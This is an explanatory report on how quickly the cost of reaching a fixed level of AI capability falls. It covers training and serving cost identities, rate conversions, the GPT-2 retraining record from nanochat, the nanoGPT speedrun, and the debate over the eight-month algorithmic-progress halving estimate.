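# How fast the cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls

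## What is held fixed, what is counted, and how the rate is stated

The cost of a fixed level of AI capability is the amount someone must pay, on a given date, to build or use a system that meets a stated standard, such as reaching a set score on an exam or finishing a programming job correctly. Once one system has met the standard, later systems usually meet it for less.

Published estimates of how fast the cost falls differ enormously. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts the yearly fall at about 40%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives 5- to 10-fold a year, and Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give 13-fold. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, found yearly rates from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the exam and the score. Something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $600 next year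 at the lowest of these rates and $1.11 at the highest.

Most of the gap between estimates comes from what each author holds fixed and which costs they count. Some of it comes only from how they state the rate, since one may report a percentage (a 40% fall) and another a multiple (a 13-fold fall).

### Training and serving

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. All of this is arithmetic, and it is measured in FLOPs. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (roughly, numbers with a decimal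 point). Training compute is the total number of these operations performed in training.

Outsiders rarely see that total, so they estimate it. One of the two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies the training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation rate. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, and the guide suggests 30% for large language models. For example, 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days at 30% utilisation.

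By convention, that count covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs and salaries, which add substantially to the cost. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), who included staff, estimated that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4. Two accurate figures for the cost of training the same model can therefore differ widely.

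Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for a user. Businesses mostly buy it through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send text to the provider's computers and get text back. The provider bills by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Input and output tokens can have different prices. Reasoning models also generate tokens before they answer, and the customer pays the output rate for these even though they aren't part of the answer, so a one-word answer can cost as much as a long one.

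The serving price is what the customer pays, not what the provider spends on electricity and chips. The difference may be a profit margin or a subsidy.

Training and serving costs should be counted separately because a developer trains a model once and can then copy the parameters to any number of machines. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the model goes on to answer 10 billion questions. Training then adds one cent to the cost of each answer, or half a cent if the model answers twice as many questions. If serving an answer costs two cents, that amount stays the same however many questions people ask. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a cost that is spread across users and one that recurs with every use.

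### Two identities

Each kind of cost is the result of two quantities that change over time. For training:

training cost = compute needed ÷ compute per dollar

Compute needed is the number of FLOP it takes to reach the chosen level. It falls as developers find better training methods and better data, and researchers call this algorithmic progress. Compute per dollar rises as chips improve faster than their prices rise. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's recent GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

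If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations (a round number, for illustration), the run of 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP costs $780,000. If, a year later, the same level needs a third of the compute and each dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, to roughly $174,000. The yearly factors multiply. Adding them also gives about 4.5 here, but only by coincidence, and the result would be badly wrong with larger factors.

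For serving:

cost per task = tokens used × price per token

Strictly, the costs of input and output have to be calculated separately, because their prices differ. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. At those prices, a question with 2,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, most of it hidden reasoning, costs 1.6 cents for input and 40 cents for output. Halving the length of the reasoning would save nearly as much as halving both prices.

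The price per token and the number of tokens needed often move in opposite directions. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens cost more (these figures imply nearly three times as much). Price per token alone would therefore have shown a large increase over those eight months.

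Cheaper chips lower the provider's costs, and serving prices already reflect some of that saving. Multiplying an observed fall in API prices by the improvement in chips therefore counts that part of the saving twice.

### Converting the rates

The simplest way to state the rate is as an annual factor, meaning how many times cheaper the same level of capability becomes in a year. With two observations m months apart, the annual factor is (old cost / new cost)^(12/m). The threefold fall in FrontierMath cost over eight months gives an annual factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2.

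Annualising a rate is somewhat unreliable when the window is short. A 17-fold drop over five months annualises to 900-fold, but nobody has seen a 900-fold drop in that case, and the rate may not last the year. Epoch AI noted that the fastest declines in its range were recent and might not persist.

Other authors prefer the halving time. A cost that falls by an annual factor F halves ln F ÷ ln 2 times in a year (ln is the natural logarithm), so

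halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln F

A cost that falls 3-fold a year halves about every 7.6 months (12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099). The same formula gives the doubling time of a quantity that grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists the training compute of leading language models as growing 5-fold a year and doubling every 5.2 months, which agrees with the formula.

Percentages need more care because they compound. If the cost falls F-fold a year, the yearly fall is 1 − 1/F and the quarterly fall is 1 − F^(−1/4). Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives his main result both as 13-fold a year and as 47% a quarter. These rates agree because a 47% quarterly fall leaves 53% of the cost after one quarter, 28% after two, 15% after three, and about 8%, or one thirteenth, after four. A percentage gain in performance per dollar is also larger than the percentage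 fall in cost it produces. AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computing by 33% a year, since 1 ÷ 1.49 is 0.67.

Economists tend to report log rates, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. A small log rate is close to the percentage change, so 0.07 is a fall of about 7%, but a large one is not. Zhu's log rate of 0.51 leaves e^(−0.51), or 60%, of the price after a year, so it is a 40% fall and an annual factor of 1.67. A 13-fold fall is a log rate of 2.56, which cannot be read as 256% because a price cannot fall by more than 100%. Log rates are useful because they add when the factors multiply, so the training example above (3-fold and 1.49-fold) becomes 1.10 + 0.40 = 1.50. Some charts use base-10 logarithms instead and give rates in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where 5-fold a year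 is 0.7.

| Annual factor | Fall in a year | Fall in a quarter | Log rate a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 33% | 9.5% | 0.40 | 20.9 months |
| 1.67× | 40% | 12% | 0.51 | 16.3 months |
| 3× | 67% | 24% | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 5× | 80% | 33% | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 90% | 44% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 13× | 92% | 47% | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| 900× | 99.9% | 82% | 6.80 | 1.2 months |

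Yearly percentage declines bunch together near the bottom of the table, even where the resulting costs differ widely. A 90% decline cuts a $1,000 bill to $100, while a 99.9% decline cuts it to about $1.

### Ways of fixing a level

Researchers who study training often hold prediction error fixed, measured as pretraining loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is low when it gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Loss is a smooth measure that anyone can compute for models of any size, but buyers have no direct use for it.

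Most work on serving prices instead fixes a benchmark score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, and counts the cost of the cheapest model that reaches it. As Epoch AI warned, small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on such exams than on other tasks, so part of the measured saving may not apply to those tasks.

Any single exam also stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right. A composite index covers a longer range of capability by fitting the scores from many exams to one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the leading model has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. However, a capability level on a composite index depends on the statistical model used to combine the exams.

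Finally, a researcher can fix a completed task, such as a program that passes its tests or a solved problem. This measure comes closest to what customers pay for, because it includes the hidden reasoning and, if the researcher counts them, the failed attempts. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to compare the total cost of finishing representative tasks, not the price per million tokens.

### An old level and the newest system

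All of these rates describe a fixed level of capability. The capability of the best system on the market changes over time, and its costs have mostly risen. Fattorini and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. The training identity accounts for that figure fairly well, since compute for leading models grows 5-fold a year and compute per dollar about 1.49-fold, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is 3.4. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check. Developers have spent the savings, and much more, on larger training runs.

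Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Total spending also reflects more customers and more research, so it doesn't show how the cost of one answer has changed.

Token prices are the exception. At three input tokens for every output token, a common assumption in this literature, the newest system, Fable 5.2, costs $16 per million tokens. GPT-4 cost $37.50 at its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's price data. Fable 5.2 is also much more capable, but it may use many more tokens on a hard question. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running whole benchmarks stayed flat or rose as models grew larger.

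In Zhu's dataset, the average list price of models rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell. Customers who always moved to the newest models could therefore have seen no drop in prices.

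## Training a GPT-2-level model: from $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It is tiny by current standards, and a hobbyist can now train an equally capable model from scratch in an afternoon, so the cost of reaching this level of capability can be compared across seven years.

The best-known comparison comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who maintains nanochat, a compact open-source program for training small chatbots. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that the original GPT-2 training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour per chip. The nanochat run took 3.04 hours on a machine that has eight Nvidia H100 chips and rents for about $24 an hour.

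2019: 32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

2026: 3.04 × $24 = $73

Training cost 589 times as much in 2019 as in 2026, a ratio Karpathy rounds to 600. A 600-fold drop over seven years is about 2.5-fold a year (600^(1/7)), so the cost halved roughly every nine months.

The measure used to compare the two models is CORE, an average of scores on 22 tests, including multiple-choice science questions. Each test is scored so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and the January model 0.2585.

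### The 2019 bill

The $43,000 figure is a reconstruction. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how long training took. A 2019 *Ask HN* thread started by sharemywin contains the same calculation (32 × 24 × 7 × 8) followed by a question mark, and the week of training seems to be an assumption. Karpathy states the week as fact without giving a source. The total is at least plausible, since *OpenGPT-2*, an outside replication, reported a training cost of about $50,000 in cloud computing.

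"32 TPU v3 chips" should also read "32 TPU v3 boards." According to Synced, $8 an hour rented a Cloud TPU v3 board with four chips, and GPT-2 used 256 processor cores at $256 an hour. At eight cores to a board, that makes 32 boards, or 128 chips. The error doesn't change Karpathy's total, because the count and the price both refer to boards. Pricing 32 chips at $2 an hour each would give a 2019 bill of $10,752 and lower the annual factor from 2.5 to 2.0. The same confusion between chips and boards affected a widely shared estimate of $245,000 for XLNet, another 2019 language model. That estimate charged the board price for every chip, and Synced corrected it to $61,440.

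### Splitting the fall into chips and software

The cost of a training run depends on the chip's hourly price, its speed, and how much chip capacity the run uses. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses peak speeds of 420 TFLOP/s for the TPU board and 1,979 for the H100 (one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second). The H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers, but the January run used 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and slower to process, so the relevant peak is half as high, about 989 TFLOP/s.

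| | 2019 | January 2026 | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $3 | 0.67× |
| Peak speed per chip | 105 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 9.4× |
| Operations the rented chips could have done at peak speed | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 94× |
| Bill | $43,008 | $73 | 589× |

An hour on an H100 costs more than an hour on a TPU v3 chip did, so the whole hardware gain came from speed. Price and speed together make 6.3-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Everything else makes 94-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. (With the 8-bit peak, the hardware share would double and the rest would halve.)

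The 94-fold part still combines fewer operations with better utilisation. The log in nanochat's *Leaderboard* records 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations for the January run, which is 50% of what the eight H100s could have done at peak speed. The count for GPT-2 is an estimate. A common rule is six operations per parameter for every training token, and Karpathy believes that GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. That gives 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion, or 9 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about 21 times as many as nanochat used and 11% of what the TPUs could have done in a week at peak speed. The 94-fold part is therefore a factor of roughly 21 from fewer operations multiplied by roughly 4.5 from better utilisation. Gundlach thinks the number of passes through the data could be off by a factor of three either way, which would change both factors but not their product.

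Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so from 50% it can at most double. Excluding the utilisation gain, the cost fell about 131-fold, or 2.0-fold a year, which is a safer rate to use in forecasts than 2.5-fold.

Gundlach made a similar split of the fall in cost from $50,000 to the $672 of an earlier replication by Karpathy in 2024. A tenfold gain in hardware and a threefold cut in operations left a factor of about 2.25 for utilisation and similar improvements. That calculation uses the 8-bit peak. With the 16-bit peak, the remaining factor is about 4.5, the same as in the 2026 split, although the inputs are too rough for the match to mean much.

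Much of the reduction in computing operations came from using data better. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text perhaps ten times. Karpathy's 2024 model matched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have saved much of the compute in 2019 by training once through a larger collection of ordinary text and better matching the amount of text to the size of the model.

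### The records of 2026

In October 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, it took 12 hours, or $288, to slightly outperform GPT-2. The project then kept a public list of records:

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Bill at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point of the list |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic |
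| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as much text per parameter update |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New training data (Nvidia's ClimbMix) |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an automated research program |

The switch to 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's theoretical peak speed but cut training time by only about 4%, partly because each training step became slightly less effective. The new data set cut it by 27%, far more than any other step in the table. Karpathy had first tried three other data sets, all with worse results. The March 9 changes came from autoresearch, Karpathy's program for letting an AI run experiments unattended. The AI had tested them on a model with half as many layers.

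Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports that the record training time had fallen to 1.65 hours by mid-March. At $24 an hour, that run costs about $40, or 1,086 times less than in 2019, which raises the average annual decline to a factor of 2.7. The cost fell unevenly, dropping about 64-fold between 2019 and the 2024 replication and then another 17-fold in under two years.

Many of nanochat's improvements came from modded-nanoGPT, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants use eight H100s to train a smaller relative of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and are timed until its loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28. The chips stay the same, so the gains come from software. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or 31-fold. Techniques taken directly from papers and software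 libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold.

The most influential invention was Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2. One record saved 30% through an architectural change, the adoption of FlexAttention, which is a ready-made tool for computing how each token relates to the others. Later steps were mostly small. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a saving of 5.3% from a table of learned values for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and 8.1% from a bundle of changes that included more 8-bit arithmetic. The records also came unevenly, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a plateau near three minutes from January to July 2025.

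In October 2026 Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a lookup table. The machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, index 37 billion tokens of text, recording what followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only one to five times in the indexed text, including bits of *Moby-Dick*, its loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, against 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints, though most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. For a cost series, 39.9 seconds is the more comparable end point, because the faster model needs a large index to reach the target loss and may not match the older models on tests such as CORE.

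The contest's annual rate of improvement also depends heavily on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in the 22 months to March 2026 is 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach treats the 2024 starting point as roughly the 2019 recipe, spreads a similar gain over seven years, and gets 1.6-fold a year. Including a further gain of roughly tenfold from better data and better use of it raises that rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

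### The same exercise with AlexNet

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this kind of study for image recognition in 2020. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, took 44 times less compute. That is a halving about every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold reduction a year. They counted operations and ignored chip prices, so their result should be compared with the 21-fold saving in operations for GPT-2, a halving every 19 months. The two rates are surprisingly close, given that the tasks and periods differ.

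In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu revisited the question with a statistical model fitted to about a hundred vision systems. Epoch AI reports that they found better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 per year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8, so the older result is well within the range.

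They found that the choice of target alone could change the estimate of algorithmic progress about tenfold. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, which makes progress look small, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes progress look enormous.

GPT-2's score is now an easy target. In September 2026, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) reported a much higher score at about the same cost as an earlier nanochat model that reached 0.310. There is no 2019 cost figure for a CORE score of 0.384. Reaching it with 2019 methods would have been very expensive, if it was possible at all, so the measured fall in cost would probably be steeper than 2.5-fold a year.

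### How far the result carries

Anyone with $73 can check the 2026 result, because nanochat publishes the code and the exact command for each record. Few other estimates of falling AI costs are based on actually retraining a model. The CORE score varies a little between runs. When Karpathy ran the March 3 recipe seven times, it ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the runs scored below GPT-2. This variation could obscure a 4% improvement from one record to the next, but it has little effect on the estimate of a 589-fold fall in cost.

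A bigger problem is that contestants know the target. They can tune the model size, data and length of training until the result just reaches it, whereas OpenAI had no such target in 2019. Gundlach adds that filtered educational text may suit HellaSwag unusually well, in which case some of the saving wouldn't appear on other tasks.

The bill covers only the final training run, so it also leaves out the cost of finding the recipe. METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors to modded-nanoGPT and estimated very roughly that each further 1% of speed costs $2,500 in human labour. Between January 2025 and March 2026 the record fell from 214 to 86 seconds, which takes about 91 such steps, or nearly $230,000 of labour. At $24 an hour for training, this saved 86 cents per run. Searching with AI agents is expensive too. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports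 that two agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips to reduce one record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At $3 an hour, those chips would cost $42,000, nearly as much as the 2019 bill for GPT-2. The 2019 figure also omits the cost of the search, and a commenter in the *Ask HN* thread suggested multiplying it by 10 or 100 for that reason. The change in a research budget could therefore differ considerably from the 2.5-fold rate.

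There is little evidence on larger models. Gundlach found that the contest's techniques gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, slightly larger at 124 million. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks not to scale, but the Muon optimizer has also worked on models hundreds of times larger. Other innovations save more as models grow, and a contest at GPT-2's size would mostly miss them. The contest's results could therefore overstate or understate the savings for a large model.

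## Training compute for a fixed prediction error: 231 published models and OpenAI's own record

GPT-2 represents a single, low level of capability, and the rate of decline measured by retraining it may not hold for larger models. Forecasters who assume that the training compute for a fixed capability falls 3-fold a year mostly rely on a statistical study of many models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. This excludes any saving from cheaper chips.

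### The scaling law and its time term

The study starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as developers train larger models on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published this one in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from the limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

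Ho and colleagues let both errors also shrink with the date:

loss = E + A·e^(−a·t) / N^α + B·e^(−b·t) / D^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b measure how fast better methods reduce each error when model size and the amount of text are fixed.

The halving time follows from asking how long progress takes to do the work of a doubling. Doubling N multiplies the second term by 2^(−α). Waiting t years multiplies it by e^(−a·t). The two are equal when t = α × ln 2 ÷ a, so after that time a model with half the parameters has the same size-related error. The corresponding time for data is β × ln 2 ÷ b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply, and the halving time T for compute is

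1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_N and T_D are the times for parameters and data.

Suppose both exponents are 0.10, a is 0.035 and b is 0.07. The parameter requirement then halves in two years and the data requirement in one, so the compute requirement halves in eight months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8). A year of progress removes only 3% of the parameter error and 7% of the data error, yet it cuts the compute requirement by nearly two thirds. Extra compute lowers loss very slowly, so matching even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute. For the same reason, an error of a few percent in the measured losses can badly distort the estimated saving.

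### What went into the fit

Ho and colleagues found more than 400 models with results on at least one of three standard test sets, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, they had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training data size, which are all the equation requires. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the team tested 25 models itself.

They then compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model, fitting each version to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred version sets E to zero, because the data are too noisy to estimate it, and gives each test set its own A and B. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results and gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

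Newer models also tended to be larger, so whichever equation is used, it's hard to tell how much of a lower loss came from the model's date and how much from its size. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they can't separate better data from better use of the same data. Over the years, researchers may also have switched to ways of measuring loss that make their models look better, though the team thinks the improvements are too large for that to explain them.

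### Two published intervals

The preprint's abstract rounds the 95% confidence interval to 5 to 14 months. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate of eight months but gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

The change in confidence level can't explain the difference, since a 90% interval from the same analysis would be narrower than a 95% one. The estimated uncertainty must have grown. The conference abstract gives no reason, but the preprint contains a possible one. When the team pooled the ten best versions of the equation, the 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, because it included uncertainty about which equation is right. The conference interval looks more like this pooled one than like the preprint's headline interval, but the team may have calculated it differently.

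The choice between them greatly affects projected costs. The table shows what a training run that costs $100 million today would cost in five years at each halving time, if the price of computing stays constant.

| Halving time | Annual factor | Fall over five years | Bill after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (conference version, fast end) | 64× | about 1 billion× | 9 cents |
| 5 months (preprint, fast end) | 5.3× | 4,096× | $24,000 |
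| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8× | 181× | $552,000 |
| 14 months (preprint, slow end) | 1.8× | 20× | $5.1 million |
| 22 months (conference version, slow end) | 1.5× | 6.6× | $15 million |

The nine-cent bill comes from the fast end of the conference interval, which mainly shows how little the data constrain the rate in that direction, so it is a poor basis for planning. The slow end is more useful to a cautious planner, and it still cuts the bill by 85%. Even rounding matters over five years, as the preprint's unrounded lower bound of 4.5 months gives a fall of about 10,300-fold, while the rounded bound gives 4,096-fold.

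### Savings that nobody has observed

The trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no direct example of a gain that large, or even of a 10,000-fold gain. Such an example would require an old model trained with an enormous amount of compute and a tiny recent model with the same loss.

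They reply that such pairs could hardly exist, since early researchers were unlikely to use that much compute on a language model. That explains why the evidence is missing, but the 22,000 figure still comes from chaining together many smaller comparisons, and it assumes that the savings at one scale would hold at another. The team acknowledges that the study provides no compelling evidence that today's full set of methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

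The retraining of GPT-2 tests a long gap directly. It needed roughly 21 times fewer operations after seven years, while halving every eight months would give about 1,450 times fewer. The comparison is imperfect because nanochat matches a set of exam scores rather than a loss, and the operation count for GPT-2 is rough. Still, those problems alone are unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 70-fold.

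### How much of the gain is the transformer?

The largest single change in the period was the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which read text one token at a time. A transformer processes the tokens of a training passage in parallel.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term to their equation. For the same model size and data, a transformer's loss is about 4.6% lower, an improvement equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). They estimate that this is about a fifth of all the progress in the period on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

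A sceptic could say that the transformer was a one-off, so the trend that includes it shouldn't be extended. The team checked for a slowdown by allowing a different rate before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was, if anything, slightly faster after each cutoff, including 2018, the first full year of the transformer. The test can't detect small changes, however. The team also tried dropping all the transformers, which left too little data: the central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8. (A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse.)

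The more serious problem is that the equation gives the transformer almost the same advantage at every size, 6.6-fold for a run of 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold for one of 10²⁵. If the true advantage grows with size, the extra gain can only appear in the time term. Because later transformers were larger, that gain would look like steady algorithmic progress.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

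Hans Gundlach and co-authors tested this experimentally in late 2025 by measuring how each of the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 affected training. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the compute savings from new algorithms grow as the amount of compute rises. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the total savings, and the team concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than the standard figure.

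Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives several of their numbers. Mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, improved efficiency about 2-fold. Five other well-known changes to the network, the training schedule and the way text is cut into tokens together improved it less than 1.5-fold. Only the transformer and one other change mattered more at larger scale. The other change was Chinchilla, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, named after a DeepMind model. Ho and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency 2- to 4-fold for the largest models of the time.

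The arithmetic of scale dependence is simple. Suppose that, with the old design, loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, and with the new one in proportion to C^(−0.06). To match a new-design run of size C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^1.2. The saving is therefore proportional to C^0.2, and it quadruples whenever the run grows 1,000-fold. If the new design saves half the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it saves 8-fold at 10²¹ and 32-fold at 10²⁴. (These exponents are invented, but any difference between the two has the same kind of effect.)

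Byrnes uses a similar case to argue that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact. In this example, developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then only train larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 10-fold in that time, the method of Ho and colleagues would show algorithmic progress of about 1.4-fold a year, even though the algorithms have not changed since 2018.

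One argument for counting this gain is that a developer in 2025 who wanted a very low loss would have saved that much compared with using LSTMs. But the saving applies only to runs of that size. A planner who wants to know the cost of a fixed level needs the saving for the run that reaches that level, and that run gets smaller every year.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at that scale the new methods are only 2.5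 times as efficient.

For a fixed level of capability, the relevant gain is the compute the company saves by using the 2026 methods to reproduce the 2025 model. That run would need less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the new methods help even less at that smaller size. If the gain keeps changing with run size in the same proportion, it is about 2.1-fold. The same year of research therefore yields a gain of 3.3-fold, 2.5-fold or 2.1-fold, depending on the calculation, and the lowest figure is the right one for projecting the compute needed for an existing level.

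Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, because their runs don't grow much between measurements. It is harder to dismiss over the eleven years that Ho and colleagues studied. They warn that some recent innovations may bring little or no benefit in small runs, where an LSTM can even beat a transformer.

By contrast, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, since they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Heavy filtering also shrinks the supply of text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages many times. The rate may therefore fall with scale for some improvements and rise for others.

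### Different things under one name

Byrnes argues that three well-known figures nearly agree only by coincidence, because each measures something different. The first is the eight-month halving. The second is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress was running at about 4-fold a year. The third is the 3-fold a year that *The Price of Progress* infers from serving prices after allowing for cheaper hardware. In Byrnes's view, this price-based figure probably reflects the training of small models to imitate better and better large ones.

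Byrnes sorts the improvements that people call algorithmic progress into five kinds:

- Changes to the core learning method, such as the network design and the optimiser. Apart from the transformer, Byrnes puts these at probably less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let a model handle long texts without running out of memory. Byrnes considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
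- Tuning for particular chips and training setups. This can save a lot at first, but it has a ceiling.
- Better training data, including text that other models wrote.
- New abilities that don't fit on an efficiency scale, such as extended reasoning and the handling of images.

Gains from tuning are the easiest to count twice. A company might get 60% utilisation from its chips, then drop to 40% after buying many more, because a larger network is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, the company may count that as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but anyone comparing the two years sees only more chips at the same utilisation. New chips that process less precise numbers quickly may also need new software to use them well. A forecaster who counts the saving under both hardware and algorithms will project too steep a fall in cost.

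Amodei's figure may have this problem. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei gives an older rate of 1.68-fold a year, says it left out efficiency and hardware, and guesses that the current rate is 4-fold. Multiplying 4 by the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar could therefore count hardware gains twice. Byrnes also finds the figure implausible over a longer period, because 4-fold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold in total.

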